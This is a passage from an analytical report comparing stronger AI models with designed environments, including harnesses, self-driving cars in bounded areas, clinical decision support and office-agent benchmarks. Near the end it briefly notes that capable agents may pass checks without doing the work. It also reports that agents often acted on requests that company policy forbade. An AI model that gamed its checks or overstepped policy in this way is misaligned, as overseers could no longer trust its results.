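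An organisation can also pay for a strong model once, to write a harness for a cheap model that does the daily work. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) tested this with GPT-5.4-mini, which averaged 49% on four benchmarks by itself. With the best harness written by another model, it scored higher than plain GPT-5.4 on all four. The method worked less well where the reasoning was hard to turn into fixed code.

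*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) describes a single model trained both to solve tasks and to edit its own harness. On text classification, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way performed about as well as Meta-Harness, which uses a much larger model to write changes to the harness.

These results support the case for capability in one respect, because a better model can do more of the design work and make it cheaper. But the harness is still separate from the model, even when a model writes it. The airline can read the harness, test it, undo a bad change and use it with another developer's model. It can't do any of this with a change to the model's parameters. The search also needs a reliable score, and somebody other than the agent has to define what counts as a correct refund.

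### Learning during a twelve-hour run

An agent can also improve during a single job. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance, measures this on 134 tasks that include scientific research, software, mathematical proofs and office work. Experts needed an average of 57 hours per task. Five models each worked on every task three times, for 12 hours at a time. The models' parameters stayed fixed, so an agent could keep what it learned only in its context or files.

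Each agent could run its own tests as often as it liked. It could also submit work to a separate judge, which checked it against hidden cases and returned a score, a verdict or a diagnosis. Averaged over all the tasks, the best score so far followed this curve:

S(t) = Sₘₐₓ / (1 + (tₘᵢₐ/t)^β)

where t is the time spent, Sₘₐₓ is the score the curve approaches, tₘᵢₐ is the time taken to reach half of it and β is how steep the rise is. The fit was extremely close (R² = 0.998), and a curve fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest to within about a point. ByteDance reports that agents' learning speed has doubled roughly every three months since September 2025. Agents that built on their earlier experience also did better than agents that repeatedly started afresh.

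The average curve is smooth, but agents were much less dependable on individual tasks, where they often made no progress for hours, improved suddenly or got worse. The curve records the best score so far, so it cannot fall even if an agent later spoils its own work. To get that best result, an organisation would again need a judge to tell which version was best.

EdgeBench therefore measures how well a model learns in an environment that experts designed to teach it. ByteDance put substantial expert effort into the tasks and kept the hidden cases where the agents couldn't read them. An airline that wanted an agent to learn its refund rules this way could let it practise on several thousand old claims, but would first have to check that staff had decided them correctly, or the agent would learn the staff's mistakes.

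## Self-driving cars in bounded areas and on all roads

An airline can let an agent practise on old claims indefinitely. A company that builds self-driving cars can also use recordings and simulations, but its cars eventually have to drive in traffic, where a mistake can kill someone. The company has to decide where the cars drive first and who supervises them. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, first removed the human driver in small, mapped areas and then added more of them. Tesla sold software that drives over a much wider area under a human driver's supervision, and expected more data and better models to make the human unnecessary.

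### How Waymo bounds the task

An operational design domain is the stated set of conditions, such as places, weather and speeds, that an automated driving system is designed to handle. A taxi service can enforce the geographic limits by refusing trips that start or end outside them. Floridi would call the domain an envelope.

Waymo also helps its cars inside that domain by giving them cameras, precise maps and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses (Salkunrakentaja, *Teslan robottitaksit kolhivat neljä kertaa ihmiskuskeja useammin*, 2026). *Tesla's Robotaxis 4 Times More Accident-Prone than Human Drivers* (Boshouwers) adds radar to the list and notes that the cameras, lidar and radar can check one another. A camera-only system has to infer the distances that lidar measures.

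When a car encounters something unusual, it can request more information from a person. That person typically advises the software and doesn't drive the car, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Waymo says this remote assistance has helped it expand safely. Waymo's cars also rely on large learned models, so comparing Waymo with Tesla does not compare hand-written rules with machine learning.

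The bounded areas where driverless cars operate are no longer small. Formosa Deportiva's *Teslas Cybercab had a rocky first month in Austin* (2026), a reposted CNBC article, reports that Waymo had over 4,000 driverless cars in 15 US markets by early October and was giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number expected if average human drivers had covered the same distance in the same areas. The first three rows below work back from its published percentages:

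| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |

If the figures for human drivers are exact, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 85% to 99% for the reduction in serious crashes and 79% to 85% for the reduction in all injury crashes. Waymo hasn't driven enough miles to test separately whether its cars reduce deaths.

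The figures for human drivers come from police reports and official mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties, on the same types of road. Waymo's researchers give more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. They also raise the count of injury crashes for human drivers, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

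Other differences are harder to remove. The researchers can't match the time of day because the mileage data are annual averages. The human figures also include drunk and distracted drivers, and many people would like to know how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver. Waymo agrees that this comparison would be useful but says nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover.

Waymo is assessing its own product, but it publishes the miles and case lists so that others can repeat the analysis. Its methods have also passed peer review, most recently in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles. Insurance claims provide a partly separate check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer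 property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers generally. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so modern safety equipment explains little of the gap. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across every driverless operator, which requires no mileage data but can't give crash rates. Its findings on intersection and single-vehicle crashes are in the same direction as Waymo's.

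This record has held up as the service has grown. Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes at about 170 million miles, and the figure is the same now, after more than a third of its total miles were driven since that report. Its injury crash rate is also similar from city to city, ranging from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. However, Waymo chose the cities and when to enter them, so its record is weak evidence of how safe it would be if it opened everywhere tomorrow. The figures also combine all its software versions, which makes it impossible to tell how much of the safety comes from a better driving system and how much from limits on where it operates.

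### Tesla's attempt at a general driver

Tesla's cars rely on cameras, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, has called lidar "a fool's errand". Owners must still supervise Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (FSD). Musk said in January 2026 that safe driving without supervision would take about 10 billion miles of training data, because the hardest traffic situations are extremely rare. Salkunrakentaja reports that owners had passed eight billion miles by February. Waymo reached 200 million driverless miles that month, yet it had the better safety record. The two totals measure different kinds of driving, but they suggest that something other than the quantity of road data made Waymo's cars safer.

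The supervised system's record is hard to interpret. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more fatal US crashes in which Tesla's driver assistance was reportedly on. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, describes a Tesla that crossed a highway median and killed a man. The public crash reports are redacted, and "engaged" means only that the software was on, not that it caused the crash or that the driver had time to intervene.

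Tesla claims that its supervised software is much safer than the average US driver, but acknowledges that differences in reporting and in vehicle age and type may skew the comparison either way. The critical newsletter *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) argues that crashes are now rising faster than mileage. It counts 414 crashes with airbag deployments off the highway in the first nine months of 2026, up 186% in a year, and 536 on highways, up 160%.

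More city driving could explain part of any such deterioration. City driving grew from 36% to 42% of FSD miles between Tesla's reports of November 2025 and October 2026. If a system has one crash per million highway miles and three per million city miles, that shift would raise its overall crash rate by 7% even if it drove as well as before. The figures also reflect both how well the car drives and how attentively its owner supervises it.

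Tesla's robotaxi service is closer to Waymo's. It began in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car to prevent crashes. By mid-January 2026 it had reported 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or about one every 57,000 miles, compared with Tesla's own figure of one minor collision every 229,000 miles for human drivers. News outlets widely repeated the claim that the robotaxis crash four times as often as people, but this comparison is weak evidence because driverless operators have to report even trivial contact, while human drivers often don't report a dented bumper. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, for example, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph. But the employees in Tesla's cars presumably prevented some crashes, so the true comparison could be better or worse for Tesla.

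People who are there to prevent crashes can also cause them. Tesla lets remote staff drive its robotaxis, and Engadget describes two crashes that happened while they were driving. In one, the safety monitor asked for help, and the remote operator drove the car over a kerb into a metal fence.

Over the summer of 2026, Tesla removed the monitors from most of its cars outside the San Francisco Bay Area. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) summarises the company's first safety report on driverless operation, which covers 3.1 million miles up to 18 October. Tesla reports no airbag deployments, no pedestrians or cyclists hit and nobody injured. It estimates that human drivers would have had 4.1 crashes with airbag deployments and 9.1 with injuries.

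The injury figure leaves out crashes in which the robotaxi did not make the first contact. In one of these, another vehicle hit an SUV and pushed it into a stopped robotaxi, and someone went to hospital. Waymo's method would count that crash. The airbag figure is more useful. If the robotaxis had airbag deployments at the rate Tesla estimates for human drivers, they would have had a 2% chance of going that far without one, so they are probably safer than that. At Waymo's rate, the chance would have been about 40%, so the result is compatible with Tesla being as safe as Waymo, but also with Tesla having three times Waymo's rate.

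The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is also investigating how Tesla certified the Cybercab, its two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). It is reviewing a petition, supported by three videos, that accuses the robotaxis of speeding near schools (*Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). Neither document finds a defect. If the petition is right, an accurate list of school zones and their hours, with a fixed speed cap in the software, could address the problem without a better AI model.

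### Why the comparison is not a clean test

The fleets differ in several ways at once:

| | Waymo | Tesla robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless fleet | Over 4,000 cars in 15 US markets (October 2026) | 1,556 cars on the Texas register (25 November 2026); also operates in Florida |
| Driverless miles published | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | 3.1 million, to 18 October 2026 |
| Main sensors | Cameras, lidar and radar | Cameras |
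| Remote staff | Advise the software | Can also drive the car |
| Injury crashes counted | Any with contact between the Waymo car and another road user or object | Only those in which the robotaxi made first contact |

The Texas figure for Tesla comes from Tesla Mag's *822 Cybercab contre 734 Model Y* (2026). Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) reports that Waymo had 1,321 cars on the same register on 17 November, and notes that a registered car isn't necessarily carrying riders.

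With so many differences, the crash records can't show that lidar is necessary or that maps are worth their cost. A cleaner test would be to run the same driving model on the same streets with and without lidar, or with and without a detailed map. Waymo's record may also be partly due to its caution in deciding when to start service in a city, which another company could copy without buying Waymo's sensors.

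### Bounding first and widening later

Tesla adopted many of Waymo's methods when it began to remove the human driver. It started in one city, kept monitors on board for months, and opened Cybercab rides in limited parts of Austin before Dallas. The service had run until 2 a.m. for much of the previous year, but by early September, with most of the monitors gone, it closed at 10 p.m., according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026). Tesla may have shortened the hours so that it could remove the monitors, though it could have had other reasons.

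Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said that overnight service would have to wait for technology planned for version 15 of the software. Tesla has said this version has roughly ten times as many parameters as earlier ones. By late November, the service was running around the clock in all eight cities. This looks like a bound that a company relaxed as its model improved, which is how Brown and Cherny expect most structure to disappear. But in September, Bay Area cars still carried a monitor because of California's permit rules, which a larger model can't change.

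The two companies now disagree more about how much equipment and preparation each new area needs than about the order of these steps. Musk argues that a camera-based system will be easier to expand, partly because every Tesla sold collects data. Waymo's 15 markets show that a mapped service can grow too, but Waymo is still far from driving on all roads. Its crash comparison excludes freeways, where it has driven relatively little, and none of the cities in the data gets much snow. The results will be less informative about London, Tokyo and Munich, where Waymo plans to open.

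Each extension also needs its own evidence. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have about 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. To be 95% confident of beating that rate, a company would need about 14 million miles without a serious crash. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in such crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance, and cars that were just as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 15% chance of having none. Tesla's 3.1 million miles are too few to show that its cars beat the human rate. Its fleet was adding about half a million miles a week in October, so it could have enough by the spring if nobody is badly hurt.

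Crash rates also exclude some failures at the edge of a design domain. Waymo counts a collision with one of its stopped cars, but not a stopped car that only blocks a street. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, some Waymo cars held up traffic by stopping at intersections where the traffic lights were out. An event like this affects many cars, so they may all need remote assistance at the same time.

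A limited service has other drawbacks for passengers. A Reuters reporter in Dallas spent nearly two hours on a five-mile Tesla robotaxi trip that normally takes 20 minutes. Other reporters ended up 15 minutes from their destinations, even though they had requested places inside the service area.

An airline that expands its refund agent's job in stages should likewise record errors separately for each type of claim. Otherwise, thousands of correct routine refunds could hide the fact that the agent has decided only a dozen strike claims.

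## Evidence from medicine, law and office work

The effects of Waymo's driving system and of the limits on where it operates can't be separated using its crash record. Studies of clinics and offices can sometimes separate the effects of the model and the setting, because researchers can change one and keep the other fixed. Other studies compare whole products that differ in both.

### An AI safety check in Nairobi clinics

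Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training followed by a supervised year. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes three systems that Penda built to help these clinicians avoid mistakes.

The first, in 2019 and 2020, used decision trees in the electronic medical record, rather than AI, to remind clinicians what to do for some common conditions. Within 12 months, adherence to national guidelines rose from 40% to over 90%, though Penda was making other improvements at the same time. The decision trees were too narrow to help with most of the problems patients brought in.

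In February 2024, Penda introduced AI Consult, which sent the clinician's notes to a language model. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* explains that the clinician had to press a button and choose one of four prompts. Clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. When Penda's staff reviewed 100 cases, they rated 85 of the responses better than neutral and none harmful.

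Penda rebuilt the tool in January 2025 so that clinicians no longer had to ask for help:

1. When a clinician fills in a field such as diagnosis or medication and moves on, the software sends the notes to GPT-4o, along with a summary of the relevant guidelines.
2. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action.
3. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the clinician can ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing.
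4. The clinician makes the decision. If the clinician changes something, the software checks the notes again.

Getting the timing right took a lot of work. Penda first considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Penda also chose speed over the extra ability of slower reasoning models, because advice is useless once the clinician has moved on.

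From January to April 2025, Penda gave the new tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. They handled 20,589 of the visits in the study, and their colleagues handled 18,990. A panel of 108 physicians, who knew nothing about the tool, then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits:

| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
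|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 11.3 |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 |

These figures imply that the share of visits with a diagnostic error fell from roughly 35% to 29%, and the share with a treatment error from roughly 55% to 48%. The tool helped, but almost half of the visits still involved a treatment error by the panel's standards.

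The new workflow wasn't enough by itself. During the first month, clinicians with the tool left almost as many red alerts unresolved as clinicians without it, for whom the software recorded alerts but didn't display them. Penda responded by having respected colleagues coach the others, asking clinicians to write their notes during the visit, and showing them how their use of the alerts compared with their peers'. They then left far fewer alerts unresolved, and the tool's effect on errors grew. A better model can't explain that growth, since Penda was still using GPT-4o. But Penda had also made the software faster during the first month, so coaching may not explain all of the improvement.

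The physicians judged only the clinicians' notes, and a tool that asks for missing details will improve the notes even if the care stays the same. This could account for part of the large fall in history-taking errors. OpenAI also funded the study and helped analyse it. Every clinician with the tool had both GPT-4o and the new workflow, so the study can't show how much a stronger model would have added.

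### Fewer errors but no clear benefit to patients

A second trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured outcomes for 9,691 patients who visited Penda's clinics between April and July 2025. GPT-4o again checked the notes in the background, according to Michigan Public (2026). Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted figures also point in opposite directions, so neither is strong evidence of benefit or harm.

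The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. If the tool had prevented 16% of treatment failures, the same proportion as for diagnostic errors in the first study, the failure rate would have fallen by 0.3 percentage points. With about 4,700 patients in each group, the standard error of the difference is also about 0.3 points. Many minor illnesses also clear up within two weeks whatever the clinician prescribes. The University of Birmingham, whose researchers ran the trial, reports in *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that clinicians with the tool did make better decisions. The two studies give good evidence that a well-placed check can change what clinicians do, but not that it makes patients healthier.

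Giving doctors a capable model without changing how they work can achieve even less. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* cites a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which doctors with access to a language model diagnosed no more accurately than doctors using conventional resources, although the model alone did better than the doctors. A more accurate model would not necessarily have helped, because the doctors were already failing to benefit from the one they had. The paper also cites a study by McDuff and colleagues in which a model did improve doctors' accuracy.

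### General models and clinical products

A hospital can buy a clinical product such as OpenEvidence, which answers doctors' questions from the medical literature and cites its sources, instead of building its own tool. In 2024, such products did much better than general models. *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (2024) found that OpenEvidence gave relevant, evidence-based answers to 24% of questions, compared with 58% for ChatRWD, which can run a new comparative study to answer a question, and between 2% and 10% for general models. The paper attributed the general models' low scores to invented facts, poor sources and the lack of anything published after their training.

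General models have since improved, and many can search the web. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, on 1,000 benchmark items, and found that the general models scored higher.

According to the *Nature Medicine* *Peer Review File*, one reviewer accepted that general models might well score higher on benchmarks but found "fundamental flaws" in the first version of the study. Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that a major concern was whether the general models had seen the benchmark answers during training. The researchers therefore added 100 questions based on real questions from physicians. Three physicians from a panel of 12 rated each answer without knowing which system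 had written it.

The published version, from June 2026, used newer models, and the general models again did better on all three tests. Marginal Revolution's *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* (2026) quotes the abstract, which also reports that the clinical products did about as well as Google Search's AI summary on the real questions.

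A reply followed within weeks. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found that physicians preferred OpenEvidence on accuracy, usefulness, sources, ease of checking and completeness. The tests on real questions differed in almost every respect:

| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
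| Clinical products | OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI | OpenEvidence |
| Source of real questions | An organisation's ChatGPT service | OpenEvidence |
| Number of real questions | 100 | 620 |
| Raters | 12 physicians at one institution | 149 physicians in 36 states |
| Method | Score each answer separately | Compare two answers side by side |
| Better rated | General models | OpenEvidence |

On accuracy, the physicians in Feng's study preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 in 45% of comparisons, preferred GPT-5.5 in about 15%, and rated the two about equal in the rest. They preferred OpenEvidence in 41% of comparisons with Gemini and 38% with Claude. These preferences don't show how often any of the systems gave dangerous advice. GPT-5.5's answers were usually shorter, which may have lowered its ratings, because physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate. Length doesn't explain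 OpenEvidence's lead over Claude and Gemini, whose answers were about as long.

Each study has a problem with independence. OpenEvidence supplied the questions for Feng's study, emailed the survey to 12,000 physicians and paid those who took part. Only 1.2% completed the survey. About half of the raters already had OpenEvidence accounts, and OpenEvidence's advantage was smaller among those who didn't. OpenEvidence accuses Vishwanath's group of hiding a conflict of interest, saying the group had asked to use its software in a competing product. The researchers stand by their results and say they disclosed their relevant interests.

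In each study, the questions came from users of one kind of system, and that kind performed better. Doctors probably ask each kind different questions. Adam Rodman, a physician who wasn't involved in the first study, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes difficult cases to a general model. A hospital can avoid this bias by collecting questions from its own staff before it chooses a system.

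The source of the questions doesn't fully explain the disagreement. In Feng's study, OpenEvidence also led on questions from HealthBench, a public benchmark on which Vishwanath and colleagues had found general models ahead, although its lead on accuracy shrank from 25 points to 14. Vishwanath's group used AI models to grade the benchmark answers, but that may not explain it either, since the AI graders Feng tested on real questions generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best. Changes in the products between the two studies may have contributed.

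Neither study isolates the value of environment design. OpenEvidence differs from its rivals in its model, its sources and the way it presents an answer, and the general models in Feng's study could search the web. A more useful test would compare a general model using OpenEvidence's sources with the same model using ordinary web search.

### Models trained for medicine

Specialised training has a weaker record than specialised sources. *OpenTumorBoard* (2026) tested nine open models on 4,844 questions from tumour boards, the meetings at which specialists discuss how to treat a patient's cancer. The medical models did no better than the general ones. Meditron3-70B, the best medical model, only matched Ministral 3 14B, a general model with a fifth as many parameters. The top-scoring model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored only 3.43 out of 5 for how closely its answers matched those of specialists.

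*Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* had a similar result, except that one medical model, MedGemma-27B, often came second. The researchers warn that the medical models also differed from the general ones in age, scale and overall ability, so the comparison doesn't show that medical training is useless. BloombergGPT and GPT-4 differed in the same ways.

A small specialised model can still outperform larger ones on a narrow task. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* describes a hospital that needed to sort patients' online requests into categories. MacBERT, a model with 0.1 billion parameters that the researchers had trained on the hospital's data, beat both a general model with 7 billion parameters and a model trained for medicine. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison was uneven because the larger models had received no examples. But the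 correct category depended on the hospital's administrative rules, such as which words identify a request for a repeat prescription. Medical knowledge would not reveal those rules, although the hospital could have put them in the larger models' prompts.

Newer general models aren't always better at clinical work either. In *LiveClin* (2026), a test based on clinical cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet outscored its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Gemini 2.0 Flash outscored Gemini 2.5 Flash, though all four models are now old.

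### Office work with an expert's plan

The most direct test of changing the environment comes from simulated office work. In *EnterpriseOps-Gym*, Malay, Nayak and colleagues (2026) built a test company with 512 software tools and wrote 1,150 tasks in areas such as customer service, IT support and human resources. To pass a task, the agent must satisfy every one of a set of database queries that check whether it reached the goal, followed company policy and left everything else unchanged.

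In one task, the agent has to attach a help article to a customer's case and email a proposed solution. Company policy requires the agent to label the article "suggested" if an automated search found it. In the published example, the agent labelled it "resolution" instead and then failed to find the customer's email address. A tool that filled in the label automatically would have prevented the first mistake, whichever model was using it.

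The best of the 14 models, Claude Opus 4.5, completed 37.4% of tasks. Malay and colleagues then gave some models a written plan for each task in the three hardest areas. Either Claude Sonnet 4.5 or a human expert wrote the plan:

| Model and plan | Customer service | IT support | Human resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no plan | 3.8% | 5.6% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, Claude's plan | 16.8% | 12.2% | 19.6% |
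| Qwen3-4B, expert's plan | 37.2% | 23.3% | 36.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no plan | 16.7% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, its own plan | 27.4% | 22.2% | 30.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, expert's plan | 55.7% | 33.3% | 56.5% |
| Best of all models, no plan | 36.4% | 28.5% | 32.1% |

Experts' plans raised the scores of three weaker models by 14 to 35 points, the widely quoted range, and Sonnet's by 16 to 39. With an expert's plan, Qwen3-4B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, beat every unaided model in customer service and human resources.

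In customer service, the plan raised Sonnet's success rate by 39 percentage points and Qwen3-4B's by 33, but it multiplied Sonnet's odds of success by about 6 and Qwen3-4B's by about 15. Which model the plan helped more therefore depends on the scale. In IT support, the smaller model gained more on both scales.

An expert's plan gives an unusual amount of help, however. The experts had already carried out each task, and they wrote down the steps that worked and how the relevant policies applied. If a company needed an expert to do this for every request, the expert could simply handle the request. A company could more realistically write one procedure for each type of request, such as lost tickets at an airline. Such procedures would probably help less than a plan for a particular case, but Malay and colleagues didn't test them.

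Their other experiments show that added structure doesn't always help. When a series of helper agents carried out Sonnet's plan, each doing one part of the task, success in customer service fell to 16.2%, slightly below the score with no plan. Splitting the work had produced a perfect run on the Towers of Hanoi, where each step needs only a short description of the current position. In office work, a later step may depend on details from several earlier ones, and those details can get lost between agents.

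The main tests supplied only the tools each task needed. When the researchers gave Sonnet up to 15 more that looked relevant but weren't needed, its average success rate stayed the same or rose slightly. Removing irrelevant tools may therefore do little to improve a well-trained model's accuracy, although removing a dangerous one is still worthwhile.

### Office work with a better model

Capability also made a large difference on these tasks. When GPT-OSS-120B had more time to reason, its success rate in file management rose from 8.6% to 41.0%. Its success rate in IT support reached only 6.1%, and the last increase in reasoning time did not improve it.

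Newer models have made further progress. Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026), an independent run of the benchmark in July, put Claude Fable 5 first with 51%. The run used a different harness and slightly fewer tasks, so the rise from 37.4% is only a rough measure of progress. Fable passed 79% of the individual checks, but missing a single requirement often made it fail the whole task. Progress seems to have slowed since then. Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA Benchmark*, the current leaderboard, includes versions of GPT-6.2 Astra, but the top score is still 51.1%.

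Agents also often failed to stop when they should have. Malay and colleagues included 30 tasks that no agent could properly complete, for example because company policy forbade the request. The best model declined and left the records untouched only 53.9% of the time.

The kinds of mistakes models make also change as they improve. In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) gave a range of models the same 150 customer-support tasks at a simulated seller of computer parts. The best model, GPT-5.2, failed about 40%. Weaker models mostly failed at using tools and planning, while stronger ones more often missed something that a sensible employee would have inferred.

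Environment design could prevent many of the weaker models' mistakes. GPT-4o, for example, searched for support tickets whose status was "high", when "high" was a priority level. A tool that rejected invalid status values would have caught this. Three other models searched for the brand "Vortex Labs", found nothing because the database spelled it "VortexLabs", and told the customer that the shop didn't sell it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as suspect and searched another way. The shop could also prevent this mistake by making its search ignore spaces.

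Stronger models' mistakes are much harder to design around. In a Surge AI study set in a simulated shop, GPT-5 had to find customer tickets that belonged under "returns". It missed one from a parent who wanted a refund for a purchase their child had made, and who mentioned that the package had arrived. The delivery meant the customer had something to return, but no simple rule would have caught the mistake. Surge AI built the shop itself and used an AI model to grade the answers, so the exact failure rate deserves some caution, but the examples are convincing because readers can see what went wrong.

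### Supplier invoices

Rui Yang Teo argues that the most expensive model may not be the best choice for a narrow job. Teo's World Economic Forum article, *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice*, is based on research for a master's degree at MIT. It describes agents that investigate errors in supplier invoices for a company that processes over $75 billion worth a year. On 44 test invoices, a setup with the strongest reasoning model resolved 91% without human help, a budget setup resolved 95%, and a mid-priced one resolved them all.

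The premium setup failed on four invoices, the budget setup on two and the mid-priced setup on none. If the premium and mid-priced setups were equally good, there would still be a 12.5% chance that all four invoices on which their results differed would favour the same setup. The test is weak evidence that the premium model was worse, but it shows that a cheaper one can be good enough.

All the failures involved duplicate invoices, which the agent had to identify by weighing five competing rules. Teo says the strongest model hesitated over borderline matches that a simpler model just flagged. If the company can say which rule takes priority, ordinary code may be able to settle these cases. If the company can't, the model's hesitation may be justified, and the agent should send the invoice to a person.

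Teo and a co-author also tested two changes to the agent's setting. When they kept the best reasoning model but used a cheaper model to read the documents, the system needed about 68% more computation per invoice because the agent had to sort out badly extracted text. Adding a supervisor that could send work back for another attempt cost more and resolved exactly the same invoices. However, the test invoices had clearly defined errors, and Teo accepts that second attempts might help with more ambiguous ones.

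One of the company's regional divisions already processes 97% of its invoices without a person, while another processes only 67% that way. Teo attributes the difficulties to things like suppliers with several bank accounts and inconsistent tax treatment, so cleaner supplier records might help the weaker division more than a new model would.

### Legal documents

A well-argued legal memo is worthless if it relies on something that isn't in the source documents. Artificial Analysis tests agents on 120 private tasks from 24 areas of legal practice, supplied by the legal-software company Harvey. Three judges mark each piece of work against a list of criteria. The current version of the test also compares the work with the source documents and gives no credit if the agent has invented anything material, even if the work meets every criterion.

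The extra check can catch errors that the marking criteria miss. Marking a contract summary against a list of criteria can show that it mentions the termination clause, but may not reveal that it also describes a clause that doesn't exist. A law firm could add the same check to its daily work, whichever model it uses, but the check would not find a relevant case that was missing from the file.

This benchmark varies the model and doesn't compare legal products with general chatbots. To compare them, a firm should give both systems the same documents and questions. It should count unsupported statements separately from omissions, because a product with a better library might reduce omissions, while a better model might reduce misreadings of the documents it finds.

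### Which tasks gained from domain structure

Sorted by what the researchers changed, the results conflict less than they first appear to:

| Task | What differed | What did better | What the task depended on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic visits in Kenya | Access to an AI check | The check, for errors in the notes | Advice that arrived in time |
| Simulated office work | The plan | An expert's plan | Company policy and the order of steps |
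| Sorting patients' requests | Model and training data | A small model trained on local data | The hospital's own categories |
| Tumour boards and HIV care | The model | General models in most cases | Broad knowledge and reasoning |
| Doctors' questions | The whole product | Disputed | Good sources or reasoning, depending on the question |
| Supplier invoices | Mainly the model | No reliable difference | A few competing rules |

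Domain structure helped most when the agent needed local knowledge, such as one company's steps for handling a complaint or when a clinician in Nairobi can still change a prescription. General models did best against specialised ones when the question already contained most of the relevant facts and the hard part was interpreting them.

The evidence for these two patterns isn't equally strong. Malay and colleagues varied both the model and the plan on the same tasks, so their study is the best test of how model and plan interact, although the plans were unrealistically good. The medical studies often compare a large, recent general model with a smaller or older specialist model, so their results partly reflect differences in size and age.

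Many jobs include both kinds of task. If an airline can tell simple refund questions from confused claims, it could use a modest model with the right page of rules for the questions and a stronger model for the claims. Rodman divides his medical questions in a similar way.

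## How designed environments fail

A less capable model that relies on written rules depends on the quality of those rules. They may not cover a customer's case, the check on the model's output may accept a wrong answer, and either the rules or the check may be out of date. A capable agent may also find a way to pass the check without doing the work. Most documented cases come from coding, where researchers can rerun an agent's work and inspect the tests that graded it.

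### Cases the designer did not foresee

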